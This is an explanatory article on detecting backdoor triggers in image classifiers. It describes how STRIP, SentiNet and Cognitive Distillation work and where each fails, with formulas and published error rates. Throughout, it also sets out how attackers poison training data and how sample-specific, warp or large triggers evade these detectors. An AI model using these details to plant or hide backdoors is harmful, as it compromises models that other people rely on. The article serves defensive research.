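# Detecting backdoor triggers by mixing images and generating adversarial perturbations: how the tests work and what they assume about the trigger

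## Backdoors, triggers and the properties a detector can use

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has planted in the network and that appears only when an image carries a trigger, which is a pattern or transformation the attacker chooses. A backdoored network classifies images without the trigger (clean inputs) about as well as a network without a backdoor, but it assigns images with the trigger (triggered inputs) to the class the attacker wants (the target class). Much of the literature calls a backdoor a "trojan".

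Two families of detectors work by altering images. One mixes a suspect image with other images and checks whether the prediction changes. The other computes adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that exploit the network's weights. It uses them either to alter the suspect image or to search the network for something that acts like a trigger. Because the defender has never seen the trigger, both families look for indirect signs of a backdoor, and whether those signs appear depends on the kind of trigger the attacker chose.

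### How a backdoor gets in

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the backdoor attack. The paper's premise is that training is expensive, so many people pay someone else to do it or download a trained network and adapt it, which lets a stranger decide what the network learns.

The simplest example uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) simulated an attack by adding a small square to the bottom-right corner of 600 of the 50,000 training digits, relabelling them as 7, and training a network on the result. The network classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and 99.86% of digits with the square as 7s. Training favours any feature that predicts the label, and the square predicts 7 perfectly in those 600 images.

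An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the training run by slipping poisoned images into a dataset that the victim collects. The attacker can also train the network and hand over the weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a research programme run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, describes a low-effort version in which someone downloads a public model, retrains it to contain a backdoor and uploads it under a similar name.

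Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the test images contain no trigger. Gu and colleagues built 90 backdoored digit classifiers, one for every pair of source and target digits. The classifiers' error on clean images was at most 0.17% higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and sometimes lower. The trigger can also be a physical object. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, their backdoored traffic-sign network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Retraining did not remove the backdoor either. After they retrained a backdoored US sign network on Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on Swedish signs with the trigger.

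### A formula for triggered images

Most of the triggers in this literature fit one formula, which Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, use as the general form:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t

Here x is the clean image, t is the trigger pattern (an image of the same size) and m is the mask, which has a value from 0 to 1 at each pixel. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The original pixel stays where m is 0, the pattern replaces it where m is 1, and the two blend for values in between. For the square on the MNIST digit, m is 1 inside the square and 0 everywhere else. For a faint picture laid over the whole image, m might be 0.2 everywhere, so a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of 255 becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131.

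The usual measure of a trigger's size is the L1 norm of its mask, which is the sum of the mask values. An opaque 4 × 4 square on a 28 × 28 digit has size 16. The faint overlay has size 0.2 × 784, or about 157, even though a person might find it harder to notice. In this field, a "small" trigger is one with a low L1 norm, not necessarily one that is hard to see.

Warps do not fit the formula, because the new value at each position comes from a neighbouring position in the same image. Setting m to 1 everywhere and letting t be the warped picture would make t different for every image, so the formula would no longer describe a trigger. The colour filters that Reese and colleagues tested, such as a sepia tone over the whole image, do not fit either, because they compute each new colour from the old one.

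### Five properties

*It works on any image.* The MNIST square makes the network read a 0, a 3 or an 8 as a 7. Gao and colleagues call such a trigger input-agnostic, and they saw that this property gives a detector something to test. A square that overrides the digit underneath it should also override another picture laid on top, so their detector, STRIP, superimposes other images on the suspect one. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends the test to text. It concludes that the test will work whatever the trigger's shape or size, as long as the trigger is input-agnostic and succeeds often, and adds that attackers always want this. That last claim is doubtful, because an attacker who only wants stop signs misread does not need a trigger that works on every sign. The TrojAI evaluators also built many networks with source-specific triggers, where a patch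 changes the prediction for one class and has no effect on the others.

A trigger can keep working when the image is disturbed, depending on the disturbance. When Gao and colleagues blended an image of an 8 carrying the trigger with images of a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn, the network classified every blend as a 7. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a 3 × 3 black-and-grey square as the trigger. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the square's grey pixels also reduced the success rate sharply, but brightening them did not. A patch may therefore survive blending but fail after a slight shift, so a claim that a trigger is "robust" means little unless it specifies how the image was changed.

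*It is small and local.* The 4 × 4 square covers about 2% of an MNIST digit. Neural Cleanse depends on this property. It searches for a pattern that makes the network assign many images to one class, and treats an unusually small pattern as the sign of a backdoor. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes the assumed trigger as one that overwrites a small area, like a sticker. A cartoon blended over the whole image and a sepia filter both lack this property.

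*It has the same pattern on every image.* Li and colleagues call a trigger static if it looks the same and sits in the same place in every training and test image, and they found that most attacks up to 2020 used static triggers. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) drops this property by generating a new pattern for each image. Having the same pattern on every image is different from working on any image, and a trigger can have either property without the other. Sample-specific triggers let the attacker activate the backdoor on any picture, though no single small pattern works on all of them. A source-specific patch looks the same wherever it appears but works only on images from some classes.

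*The trigger stands out from the features of the target class.* The inner layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, its activations. The network recognises a genuine 7 by its strokes but labels a triggered 8 as a 7 because of the square, so the two images' activations ought to differ. In the traffic-sign networks of Gu and colleagues, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. In an MNIST network studied by Wang and colleagues, the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor had an average activation of 1.19 on clean images and 4.74 on triggered ones. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes two older detection methods that build directly on this difference. One splits the activations of each class into two clusters and measures how well they separate; the other scores each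 image by how far its activations stray along the main directions of variation within its class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks that pull the activations of triggered images towards those of the target class, which makes the two much harder for these methods to separate.

### What the defender holds

An input-level detector judges one image at a time, usually while the network is in service. Gao and colleagues assume a defender who can send images to the network and read the output probabilities, and who has a small set of clean images but has never seen a triggered one. This defender doesn't need the network's weights. Some defenders see only the predicted label. Others also have the weights, which a detector needs if it computes an adversarial perturbation from the network's gradients (how the output shifts as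 each pixel changes).

A model-level detector judges the network itself, usually before anyone relies on it. There is no suspect image yet, so the detector must look for signs of a backdoor in the network. Wang and colleagues assume the defender has the trained network with its weights, a set of correctly labelled clean images and enough computing power to run an optimisation. Their method reports whether the network is backdoored, identifies the likely target class and produces an approximate trigger. The TrojAI programme chose model-level detection because organisations that buy or download a model often cannot see its training data. Its contestants received other networks already marked as clean or backdoored, from which they could learn to tell the two apart. The first image round supplied 1,000 of these networks, while some later rounds supplied only one clean and one backdoored network.

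A verdict on an image and a verdict on the network cannot replace each other. If an input-level detector correctly flags an image, the network very probably has a backdoor, but an image that passes provides almost no information about the network, since the attacker may not have used the trigger yet.

A third kind of defender holds the training set and has one advantage, which is that the set already contains the triggered images, though nobody has marked them. The two activation methods above were designed for this situation. A defender who receives only a finished network cannot use them in the same way.

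### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an image x, computed from the model, that changes the model's prediction, so that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). The size of δ stays below a limit ε, which is often low enough that a person sees no difference. The perturbation normally works only on the image it was computed for. A universal adversarial perturbation is one change v that works on most images, so that f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for most x. Gu and colleagues, summarising earlier work, note that some universal perturbations computed for one network architecture also work on another.

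Neither kind requires tampering with the network. A clean network already has such weaknesses, and the attacker finds them after training. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the trigger first, and training then makes the network respond to it. The trigger therefore does not need to be optimised and can be something as ordinary as a Post-it note.

Wang and colleagues also argue that a trigger works on arbitrary images, whereas an adversarial change is useless on any image other than the one it was made for. This is true of ordinary perturbations but not of universal ones. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) argues that the definition of a backdoor in *Neural Cleanse* is equivalent to that of an adversarial patch, a visible pattern computed after training that fools the network wherever it is placed. If so, the practical difference between them is size. Patches that fool networks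 without a backdoor tend to be large relative to the image, while triggers tend to be small. This pattern is only empirical, and an attacker could break it by using a large trigger.

The TrojAI evaluators had trouble telling triggers from adversarial examples in practice. Reese and colleagues write that a patch that causes strong misclassification could be either, and that the network's behaviour alone does not show which. To make the two easier to distinguish, they trained their networks to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable, but false alarms remained a major difficulty throughout the programme.

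### Measuring success and error

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. Li and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class, but the formula Abbasi and colleagues give covers the whole test set. With ten equally common classes and an accurate network, a trigger that has no effect scores about 0% by the first formula and about 10% by the second.

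An input-level detector gives each image a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. The false rejection rate is the share of clean inputs it wrongly flags, and the false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs it wrongly passes. Lowering the threshold catches more triggered images but also flags more clean ones. Papers use different names for these errors. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022), for instance, reports false negative rates (false acceptance) at false positive rates (false rejection) of 1%, 5% and 10%.

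The defender can set the false rejection rate in advance, but not the false acceptance rate. A few clean images are enough to find the threshold that about 1% of clean inputs exceed, but without triggered images the defender can't know how many triggered inputs will fall below it. Published false acceptance rates come from researchers who planted the trigger themselves. Gao and colleagues, for example, report an overall false acceptance rate below 1% at a preset false rejection rate of 1%.

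Even with error rates that low, most flags can be false when triggered images are rare. Suppose a detector receives 10,000 clean images and 10 triggered ones, and both its error rates are 1%. It flags about 100 clean images and nearly all 10 triggered ones, so roughly one flag in eleven is correct.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that triggered inputs tend to look less suspicious than clean ones. For model-level detectors, the comparison is between backdoored and clean networks. TrojAI first scored its contestants by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers, and later switched to AUROC because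 teams were spending their effort on calibrating probabilities.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at a low false rejection rate. If every triggered image scores higher than 95% of clean images but lower than the other 5%, the AUROC is 0.95. At a false rejection rate of 1%, however, the threshold lies among the scores of those top 5% of clean images, so the detector misses every triggered image.

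## Superimposing other images on the suspect image

Gao and colleagues built the detector STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", to exploit input-agnostic triggers. It perturbs the suspect image by laying a clean image over it, and the clean images need no labels.

### The procedure

For a suspect image x, the defender takes these steps:

1. Make N copies of x, and draw N clean images z₁, …, z_N at random from a held-out set.
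2. Blend each copy with one of the clean images, pixel by pixel: bₙ = α·x + β·zₙ.
3. Run the N blends through the network, which returns a probability for each of its M classes.
4. Compute the entropy of each blend's probabilities, and average the N entropies.
5. Flag x as triggered if the average is at or below a boundary fixed in advance.

Entropy measures, in bits, how undecided the network is about a blend. If yᵢ is the probability the network gives to class i, the entropy of the nth blend is

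Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

and the score of the suspect image is the average over all the blends:

H = (1/N) Σₙ Hₙ

The entropy is 0 when one class gets all the probability. It reaches its maximum of log₂ M bits when all M classes are equally likely, so the maximum for ten classes is 3.32 bits. A 60–40 split between two classes gives 0.97 bits, and a 95–5 split gives 0.29 bits.

A photograph of a cat blended with one of a truck is a poor example of both classes, so the network tends to spread probability across several classes, which raises the entropy. If the suspect image contains a strong trigger, the network gives nearly all the probability to the target class whatever the overlaid image shows, and the average entropy stays close to 0. An image with low average entropy is therefore suspicious.

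The weights α and β determine how much of the trigger remains in the blend. Gao and colleagues say they used the addWeighted function from the image-processing library OpenCV, but they don't give the weights. With α and β both at 0.5, a white square on a black background turns mid-grey. With both at 1, it stays white because the function caps the sum at full brightness. Li and colleagues found that darkening a trigger could sharply reduce its success rate, so a low α may weaken the trigger along with the rest of the image. *TimeGuard* (2026), which adapts STRIP to networks that forecast time series, tunes the mixing strength, trying 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 with 100 clean stretches of data per test input.

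### Setting the boundary from clean images

To set the boundary, the defender scores a batch of clean images in the same way and looks at the distribution of the scores. Gao and colleagues assume a normal distribution, which two numbers describe completely, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. The defender then chooses a false rejection rate. For 1%, the boundary is the value that 1% of a normal distribution falls below:

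boundary = μ − 2.33σ

On CIFAR-10 with a small trigger, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The formula gives a boundary of 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27. The published boundary is 0.28, a difference that rounding in the mean and standard deviation can explain. A false rejection rate of 0.5% lowers the boundary to 0.20, while 2% raises it to 0.36.

Each network needs its own boundary. Clean digits scored only 0.196 on average with the MNIST network, so the CIFAR-10 boundary of 0.28 would flag most of them (about 87%, if the scores are normally distributed).

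The boundary depends only on the low tail of the entropy distribution, where the assumption of normality is weakest. A normal curve extends below zero, but entropy cannot be negative. When Gao and colleagues set the false rejection rate to 0.05% for the MNIST network, they got a negative boundary, so no image could fall below it. They left that setting out of their evaluation.

Their follow-up paper, *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, drops the assumption. It sorts the clean scores from lowest to highest and sets the boundary by rank, so with 2,000 clean images and a false rejection rate of 1%, the boundary is the 20th lowest score. This is safer but needs more clean images. A defender with only 100 would be basing a 1% boundary on a single image's score.

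### Confidence or agreement?

Gao and colleagues explain STRIP as a test of whether the predicted class changes when the suspect image is blended with different images. To illustrate this, they blended an image with 1,000 random digits and plotted the predicted labels. The labels varied for a clean 7, 0 or 3, but the network predicted 7 every time when the same digits carried the trigger.

The formula computes the entropy of each blend's prediction separately and averages the results, so it measures how uncertain the individual predictions are but not whether they agree with one another.

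Suppose that N is 3 and the network classifies one blend as a cat, one as a ship and one as a truck, each with probability 1. Each prediction has an entropy of 0, so H is 0 and STRIP flags the image as triggered. But the distribution of labels across the blends, with a third in each class, has an entropy of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, which would mark the image as clean.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. Suppose the network gives the target class a probability of 0.6 for every blend and spreads the other 0.4 evenly over the nine remaining classes. The label never changes, so the entropy of the labels is 0. But each prediction has an entropy of 2.24 bits, so the published formula classifies the image as clean by a wide margin.

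The entropy of the average of the N probability lists equals H plus a second term that measures how much the predictions differ across the blends. The published score includes only H. In the cat, ship and truck example, H is 0 and the second term is 1.585 bits.

In practice the formula still works when the trigger is strong, because the network's predictions are then both confident and consistent. It also works on most clean images, since blending usually lowers the network's confidence as well as making its predictions vary. The drop in confidence differs a good deal between tasks. The clean CIFAR-10 average of 0.97 bits corresponds to a 60–40 split between two classes, while the MNIST average of 0.196 corresponds to about 97–3, so the MNIST network was rather confident even about two digits laid on top of each other. To fall below the MNIST boundary at a false rejection rate of 1%, an image's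 blends must be classified with about 99.7% confidence on average, which leaves very little room between clean and triggered digits.

Later papers describe the score in ways that fit one reading or the other. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) describes consistently low entropy in the predictions across blended inputs, which fits the formula. *NCCR* (2025) refers to "the entropy of the predicted class after perturbation", which sounds more like the spread of labels. *TimeGuard* uses "prediction randomness", which could be either. These descriptions are too loose to show what the code computes, so two papers that both report results for "STRIP" may not have computed the same quantity.

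A label-based version would work for a defender who sees only the predicted class, whereas the published formula needs the class probabilities.

### Error rates on three datasets

Gao and colleagues trained small backdoored networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images in 43 classes. For each trigger, they scored 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, with N = 100. The triggers succeeded on at least 99.86% of images. The table gives the results at a false rejection rate of 1%.

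| Dataset | Trigger | Mean clean score | Standard deviation | Boundary | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nine-pixel square | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST | Heart the size of the image | 0.189 | 0.071 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB | Small | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.081 | 0% |

The first row contradicts the paper's text. Gao and colleagues write that a 1% false rejection rate always kept false acceptance below 1% in their case studies, but at that rate STRIP missed 37 of 2,000 digits (1.85%) carrying the MNIST square, the trigger the paper uses to explain the method. Getting false acceptance below 1% required a false rejection rate of 3%, at which STRIP missed 0.75% of the triggered digits. The abstract's "overall" figure of less than 1% is true only as an average, with one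 case at 1.85% and the others at zero.

The square trigger failed on 0.14% of images, which would be about three in 2,000, so not all the misses are digits on which the trigger failed.

In the other cases, the scores clearly separated triggered images from clean ones. With the small trigger on CIFAR-10, the highest score among triggered images was 7.74 × 10⁻⁹ and the lowest among clean images was 0.029. The test missed none of the 2,000 triggered images, which is strong evidence that it works for that network and trigger, although the true false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 0.15%.

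The claim of 0% for both errors at once deserves less weight because a defender gets it by placing the boundary at the lowest clean score. None of the clean images used to set the boundary can fall below it, but a new clean image might well do so.

The quality of the network also affected detection. With a shallow CIFAR-10 network that classified only about 70% of clean images correctly, STRIP missed 0.6% of images carrying the large trigger at a false rejection rate of 1%. With the deeper network it missed none. Gao and colleagues examined the missed images and found that in most of them the trigger no longer made the network choose the target class. These misses do not harm the defender, so a false acceptance rate that includes them overstates the danger. Published rates differ in whether they include them.

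### Large triggers and several triggers at once

The procedure doesn't use the trigger's size, which Gao and colleagues present as an advantage over methods that look for small patterns. To test this, they laid a 70% transparent Hello Kitty cartoon over the whole of each CIFAR-10 image. In the earlier trigger notation, m is 0.3 at every pixel, so its L1 norm is 0.3 × 1,024, or about 307. The backdoor worked on 99.98% of triggered images.

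The highest triggered score was 0.0024 and the lowest clean score was 0.0035, so a boundary between them would classify all these images correctly. The gap is about 1/25 as wide as the gap for the small CIFAR-10 trigger, but this matters only if no clean images may be flagged. The usual boundaries, which flag 1% of clean images, were around 0.3 on this dataset, far above every triggered score.

The next tests used two CIFAR-10 networks, each with ten triggers. In the first, each trigger was a pattern shaped like a digit and had its own target class, so an attacker could reach any class. All ten triggers worked every time. At a false rejection rate of 0.5%, the highest false acceptance rate was 0.1%, for the trigger that led to "airplane". For most of the others, the clean and triggered scores did not overlap. In the second network, all ten triggers led to the same class, and the clean and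 triggered scores did not overlap either.

Other triggers the network has learned don't make an input-level test such as STRIP harder. A triggered image carries one trigger, and STRIP checks only whether the network's prediction for that image persists when other images are blended into it. A model-level search is harder because it usually identifies the target class by how it differs from the rest, and in the first of these networks every class is a target.

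### What the check costs

Checking a suspect image requires N extra classifications. Gao and colleagues timed the check on the GTSRB network with N = 10. Making the ten blends took 0.1 ms and classifying them took 6.025 ms, for a total of 6.125 ms. Classifying an image normally took 4.63 ms, so the paper reports that the check alone takes 1.32 times the normal inference time. A system that classifies the image and then checks it would take 10.755 ms, or 2.3 times as long as classification alone. Classifying the blends in parallel would reduce this time.

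The error rates in the table were measured with N = 100, but the timing was measured with N = 10. This difference doesn't matter for GTSRB, because its clean and triggered scores stopped overlapping at around N = 10. For the MNIST square, the trigger that caused trouble, the paper gives error rates only at N = 100. If the time grew in proportion to N, the check would take about 60 ms on the GTSRB network at N = 100.

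A defender can choose N without any triggered images. Clean images get different scores partly because the images themselves differ and partly because each is mixed with a different random set of overlays. Increasing N reduces the variation caused by the overlays but not the variation caused by the images. The defender therefore raises N until the standard deviation of the clean scores stops changing much.

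### A borrowed network, text and audio

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* tests a CIFAR-10 network with traffic signs as overlays, and a traffic-sign network with CIFAR-10 photographs as overlays. The false acceptance rate was 0% at every setting, including the lowest boundaries. So the overlays don't need to resemble the network's training data, but the images used to set the boundary still should, because they represent the clean images the network will receive in use.

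The same paper reports one test on a network that its team had not trained, and STRIP did much worse. This was a backdoored traffic-sign network released by Wang and colleagues, whose trigger is a white square of 2 × 2 pixels. STRIP missed 7.30% of triggered images at a false rejection rate of 3%, and 5.95% at 5%. The paper attributes this to a weak backdoor, because the trigger succeeded on only 97.44% of images. That explains at most part of the result. Even if the misses at the 3% rate included every image on which the trigger failed, nearly 5% of the triggered images would still have fooled the network and passed the check. The abstract nevertheless says that both error rates are always 0% for vision.

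Adding two texts together makes no sense, so for text the method replaces 70% of the words with distinctive words from another text. For audio, it adds another clip. At a false rejection rate of 3%, the false acceptance rate ranged from 0.15% to 3.50% on three text networks. It was 3.55% and 5.45% on two audio networks, excluding clips on which the trigger no longer worked. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the text results were much worse, with false acceptance reaching 19.6% on one network that sorts consumer complaints.

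One of the text tasks had only two classes, positive and negative film reviews, which caused a problem that could also arise with images. When words from one positive review replace words in another, the prediction is unlikely to change, so a clean review looks triggered. When the replacement words came from both classes, STRIP missed 10.3% of triggered reviews at a false rejection rate of 3%. Taking them only from the opposite class cut the miss rate to 2.05%.

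### What the test takes for granted

STRIP needs an input-agnostic trigger, and Gao and colleagues concede that it is not effective against source-specific ones. The trigger also has to survive blending at whatever weights the defender uses. In their paper, patches and bold overlays survived, as did a largely transparent patch, but a pattern that depends on fine relations between neighbouring pixels is less likely to.

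The test also requires the network to become less confident about clean images when they are blended with others. An attacker who trained the network has some influence over this. Gao and colleagues built a network with similar entropies for clean and triggered inputs, although the entropies for clean inputs were so abnormally high that a defender could have noticed.

The claim that attackers always want the kind of trigger STRIP catches is more plausible for a printed sticker, which must still work when the lighting and angle change. It is much less plausible when the attacker can edit the image file directly, because a digital trigger doesn't have to be photographed.

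### STRIP as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who propose new detectors still run STRIP for comparison, and their results show how well it detects triggers that its inventors did not choose. These researchers all want to show an improvement, so they have no reason to tune STRIP carefully.

The largest set of results comes from Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, who used detectors to find poisoned images in a training set. They trained a preliminary network on the suspect data and then tested each image, using the original code and recommended settings for the older methods where they could. Every attack succeeded on more than 90% of triggered images. These are their results for STRIP on CIFAR-10 with classes of equal size:

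| Kind of trigger | Triggered images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Picture blended over the image (Blend) | 84.4% | 15.6% |
| Wave pattern over the image (SIG) | 94.3% | 22.1% |
| Sample-specific pattern (ISSBA) | 48.6% | 19.7% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 13.3% | 29.9% |

STRIP still worked best on patches, but it wrongly rejected clean images ten times as often as Gao and colleagues aimed for. With the warp, it flagged clean images more than twice as often as triggered ones, which is worse than guessing. The blended picture was also harder to detect here than Hello Kitty was, which suggests that the perfect Hello Kitty result depended partly on that cartoon, its opacity or the blending weights.

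*NCCR*, an unfinished preprint, reports a similar pattern using the F1 score, which combines the share of triggered images caught with the share of flags that are correct. STRIP scored 0.988 on CIFAR-10 patches, 0.742 on blended pictures and 0.645 on the wave pattern. If half the images were triggered, flagging every image would score 0.667. The wave result is hard to reconcile with the 94.3% in the table, though differences in the trigger's strength, the blending weights or the entropy computed could each explain the gap. *NCCR* suggests that disturbing the image destroys a faint blended trigger.

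Simple triggers are also easier for STRIP to detect in quite different kinds of input. *IDEA* (2026) tests detectors on agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean steps, STRIP caught 93.7% of steps with a patch trigger and flagged 1.1% of clean ones, but it caught at most 16.9% of steps with any other kind of trigger. *STEP* (2026) tests networks that recognise speakers by voice. STRIP reached AUROCs of 0.9997 and 1.0000 on two triggers, each a sound that works when added to any recording. However, *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) found an entropy test of this kind ineffective on networks that label every pixel.

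Lin and colleagues also found that class imbalance in the training set weakens STRIP, a problem unrelated to the trigger. When the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest ones, STRIP caught 49.5% of the patch triggers, down from 98.5%, and its false rejections rose from 10.3% to 22.4%. The backdoor still succeeded on over 90% of triggered images. They attribute STRIP's decline to the low entropy of clean images from the rare classes, which it treats as suspicious because it uses the same entropy boundary for every class.

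## Isolating the decisive part of an image and mixing it with other content

STRIP blends the whole suspect image with other images, which fades the trigger along with everything else. Two other detectors first look for the part of the image that decides the prediction. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) cuts that part out and pastes it onto clean images at full strength. Cognitive Distillation, from *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), leaves it in place, replaces the rest of the image with a random colour and measures how little of the image it must keep to preserve the prediction. Unlike STRIP, both methods need the network's weights.

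### Cutting out a region and pasting it elsewhere

SentiNet targets visible patterns that sit in one small, contiguous part of an image and work on any image. Patch triggers and adversarial patches both fit this description.

SentiNet finds the region with Grad-CAM, a standard method for showing which parts of an image raised a class's score. The last layers of an image network produce feature maps, which are coarse grids recording where in the image each feature appears. Grad-CAM computes how strongly the class's score responds to each map, averages this over the grid to get a weight wₖ, and adds up the weighted maps:

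heatmap = max(0, Σₖ wₖ·Aₖ)

Aₖ is the kth feature map. SentiNet keeps every position where the heatmap exceeds 15% of its highest value.

This region often includes too much. In a face-recognition network with a trigger in the corner of the image, the heatmap covered both the trigger and the face. SentiNet therefore splits the image into segments, classifies each one and records the two most confident classes other than the original prediction. It makes a heatmap region for each of these classes and subtracts it from the first region. If a segment containing the face is classified as the person's real identity, the subtraction removes the face and leaves the trigger.

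SentiNet then pastes the region onto clean images (100 in the experiments) and counts how many the network assigns to the class it predicted for the suspect image. A trigger should make the network predict that class for nearly every image, while a dog's ear usually won't make it classify a photograph of a truck as a dog.

### The inert control and the boundary

A large region can change predictions just by hiding what is underneath. To measure this effect, SentiNet fills the same region with an inert pattern, usually random noise, pastes it onto the same images, and records the network's average confidence. Low confidence means that the region covered too much of each image, while high confidence means that enough remained visible to classify, so any change in predictions in the first test came from the region's content.

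Each suspect image therefore gets two scores, the number of other images on which it fools the model and the model's average confidence under noise. Both are high for a small patch trigger. Clean images usually fool the model on few other images, and those that fool it on many tend to do so with large regions that also lower the confidence under noise.

SentiNet uses only clean images to set its boundary. It plots the two numbers against each other, divides one axis into intervals, takes the highest clean point in each interval and fits a curve to those points. Some clean images still fall outside the curve, and SentiNet uses their distances from it to decide how far outside an image can lie before being flagged. Unlike STRIP, SentiNet doesn't let the defender choose the false rejection rate.

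### Error rates on three networks

Chou and colleagues tested two backdoored networks that other researchers had released and one network without a backdoor, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They counted an undetected pattern as a miss only if it had fooled the network.

| Network | Pattern in the image | Images that fooled the network | Share of these caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
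|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, backdoored | Square trigger | 368 of 400 | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Road signs, backdoored | Yellow flower | 134 of 145 | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet, no backdoor | One adversarial patch | 338 of 400 | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, no backdoor | Two adversarial patches | 369 of 400 | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, no backdoor | Printed patch, filmed | 541 of 541 frames | 93.7% | 9.8% |

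The paper reports that SentiNet caught 96.22% of attacks and passed 95.36% of clean images on average. These averages leave out the printed patch and count the face network twice, once for each of two inert patterns. Only two of the networks had backdoors, and SentiNet did far worse on one than on the other, so the table is little help in predicting how well it would do on another backdoored network.

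Chou and colleagues attribute the poor road-sign result to coarse heatmaps. The layer that Grad-CAM used in that network has a 12 × 12 grid, compared with 16 × 16 in the face network, so the cut-out region was more likely to include unrelated parts of the sign. Another possible cause, which they didn't test, is that the flower trigger may have worked less well on signs other than stop signs. The attackers had trained the network to misread stop signs with a flower on them, but the test pasted the cut-out region onto images drawn equally from all classes. In that case, the test would have missed the trigger even with a perfect heatmap.

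The check is slow. It took 4.9 seconds in all, with 2 seconds for segmentation, 0.4 for the heatmaps and 2.5 for classification. The paper's total of 2.5 seconds assumes that better code would cut the classification time to 0.1 seconds.

### Why a large trigger defeats the paste test

In a clean close-up of a dog, the decisive region might fill 80% of the frame. Pasting that region onto 100 clean images leaves only a border of each one visible, and the network might label 95 of them as dogs. Filling the same region with noise instead might lower the network's average confidence to 0.2.

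A trigger covering 80% of an image could easily produce the same two numbers, 95 images fooled and a confidence of 0.2, and no boundary can separate two images with the same values. The inert control shows that the region covers too much of the image, but not whether it also contains a trigger.

Chou and colleagues observed this with adversarial patches. As the patches grew, average confidence under noise fell. When the ratio of patch size to image size was above 0.35, a partly transparent patch could fall below the boundary and still fool the network 90% of the time. They add that a large enough picture of a real toaster has the same effect as a patch designed to make the network predict "toaster", and ask what should count as an attack in that case. A backdoor is clearly an attack, because someone planted the response, but the paste test gives the same result whether or not the response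 was planted.

A faint picture blended over the whole image interferes with an earlier step of SentiNet, because there is no separate region to cut out. Two papers that propose new attacks report this kind of failure. In *CUBA* (2025), the trigger covers the whole image, and the heatmaps of clean and triggered images look very similar. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) finds no visible difference between the heatmaps of a clean network and those of a network backdoored with a sample-specific trigger. These comparisons show that SentiNet's first step fails on such triggers, but they don't measure how often the complete test would be wrong.

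### The smallest mask that preserves the output

Cognitive Distillation searches for a mask m that marks the parts of the suspect image to keep. It has nothing to do with the mask an attacker used to place a trigger. The altered image is

x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·δ

where δ is a random colour. The method looks for the mask that minimises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β·TV(m)

The first term is the sum of the absolute differences between the network's outputs for the original and altered images. The output f can be the logits (the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities) or the activations of the last convolutional layer. This comparison doesn't require a label for the image.

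The second term is the mask's L1 norm, so discarding pixels lowers it. Huang and colleagues set α to 0.01 for logits on CIFAR-10. With that setting, discarding 100 fully kept pixels lowers this term by 1, which lowers the whole objective if the logits change by less than 1 in total and the third term stays the same.

TV stands for total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring mask values. It favours smooth masks over scattered dots. Changing β had little effect on detection but made the masks easier to interpret.

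The random colour changes at each of the 100 search steps per image. An earlier version used black. Masking a black pixel then changed nothing, so the search discarded the dark half of a black-and-white trigger and kept only the white squares. With a changing colour, the mask also has to keep dark pixels if the prediction depends on them.

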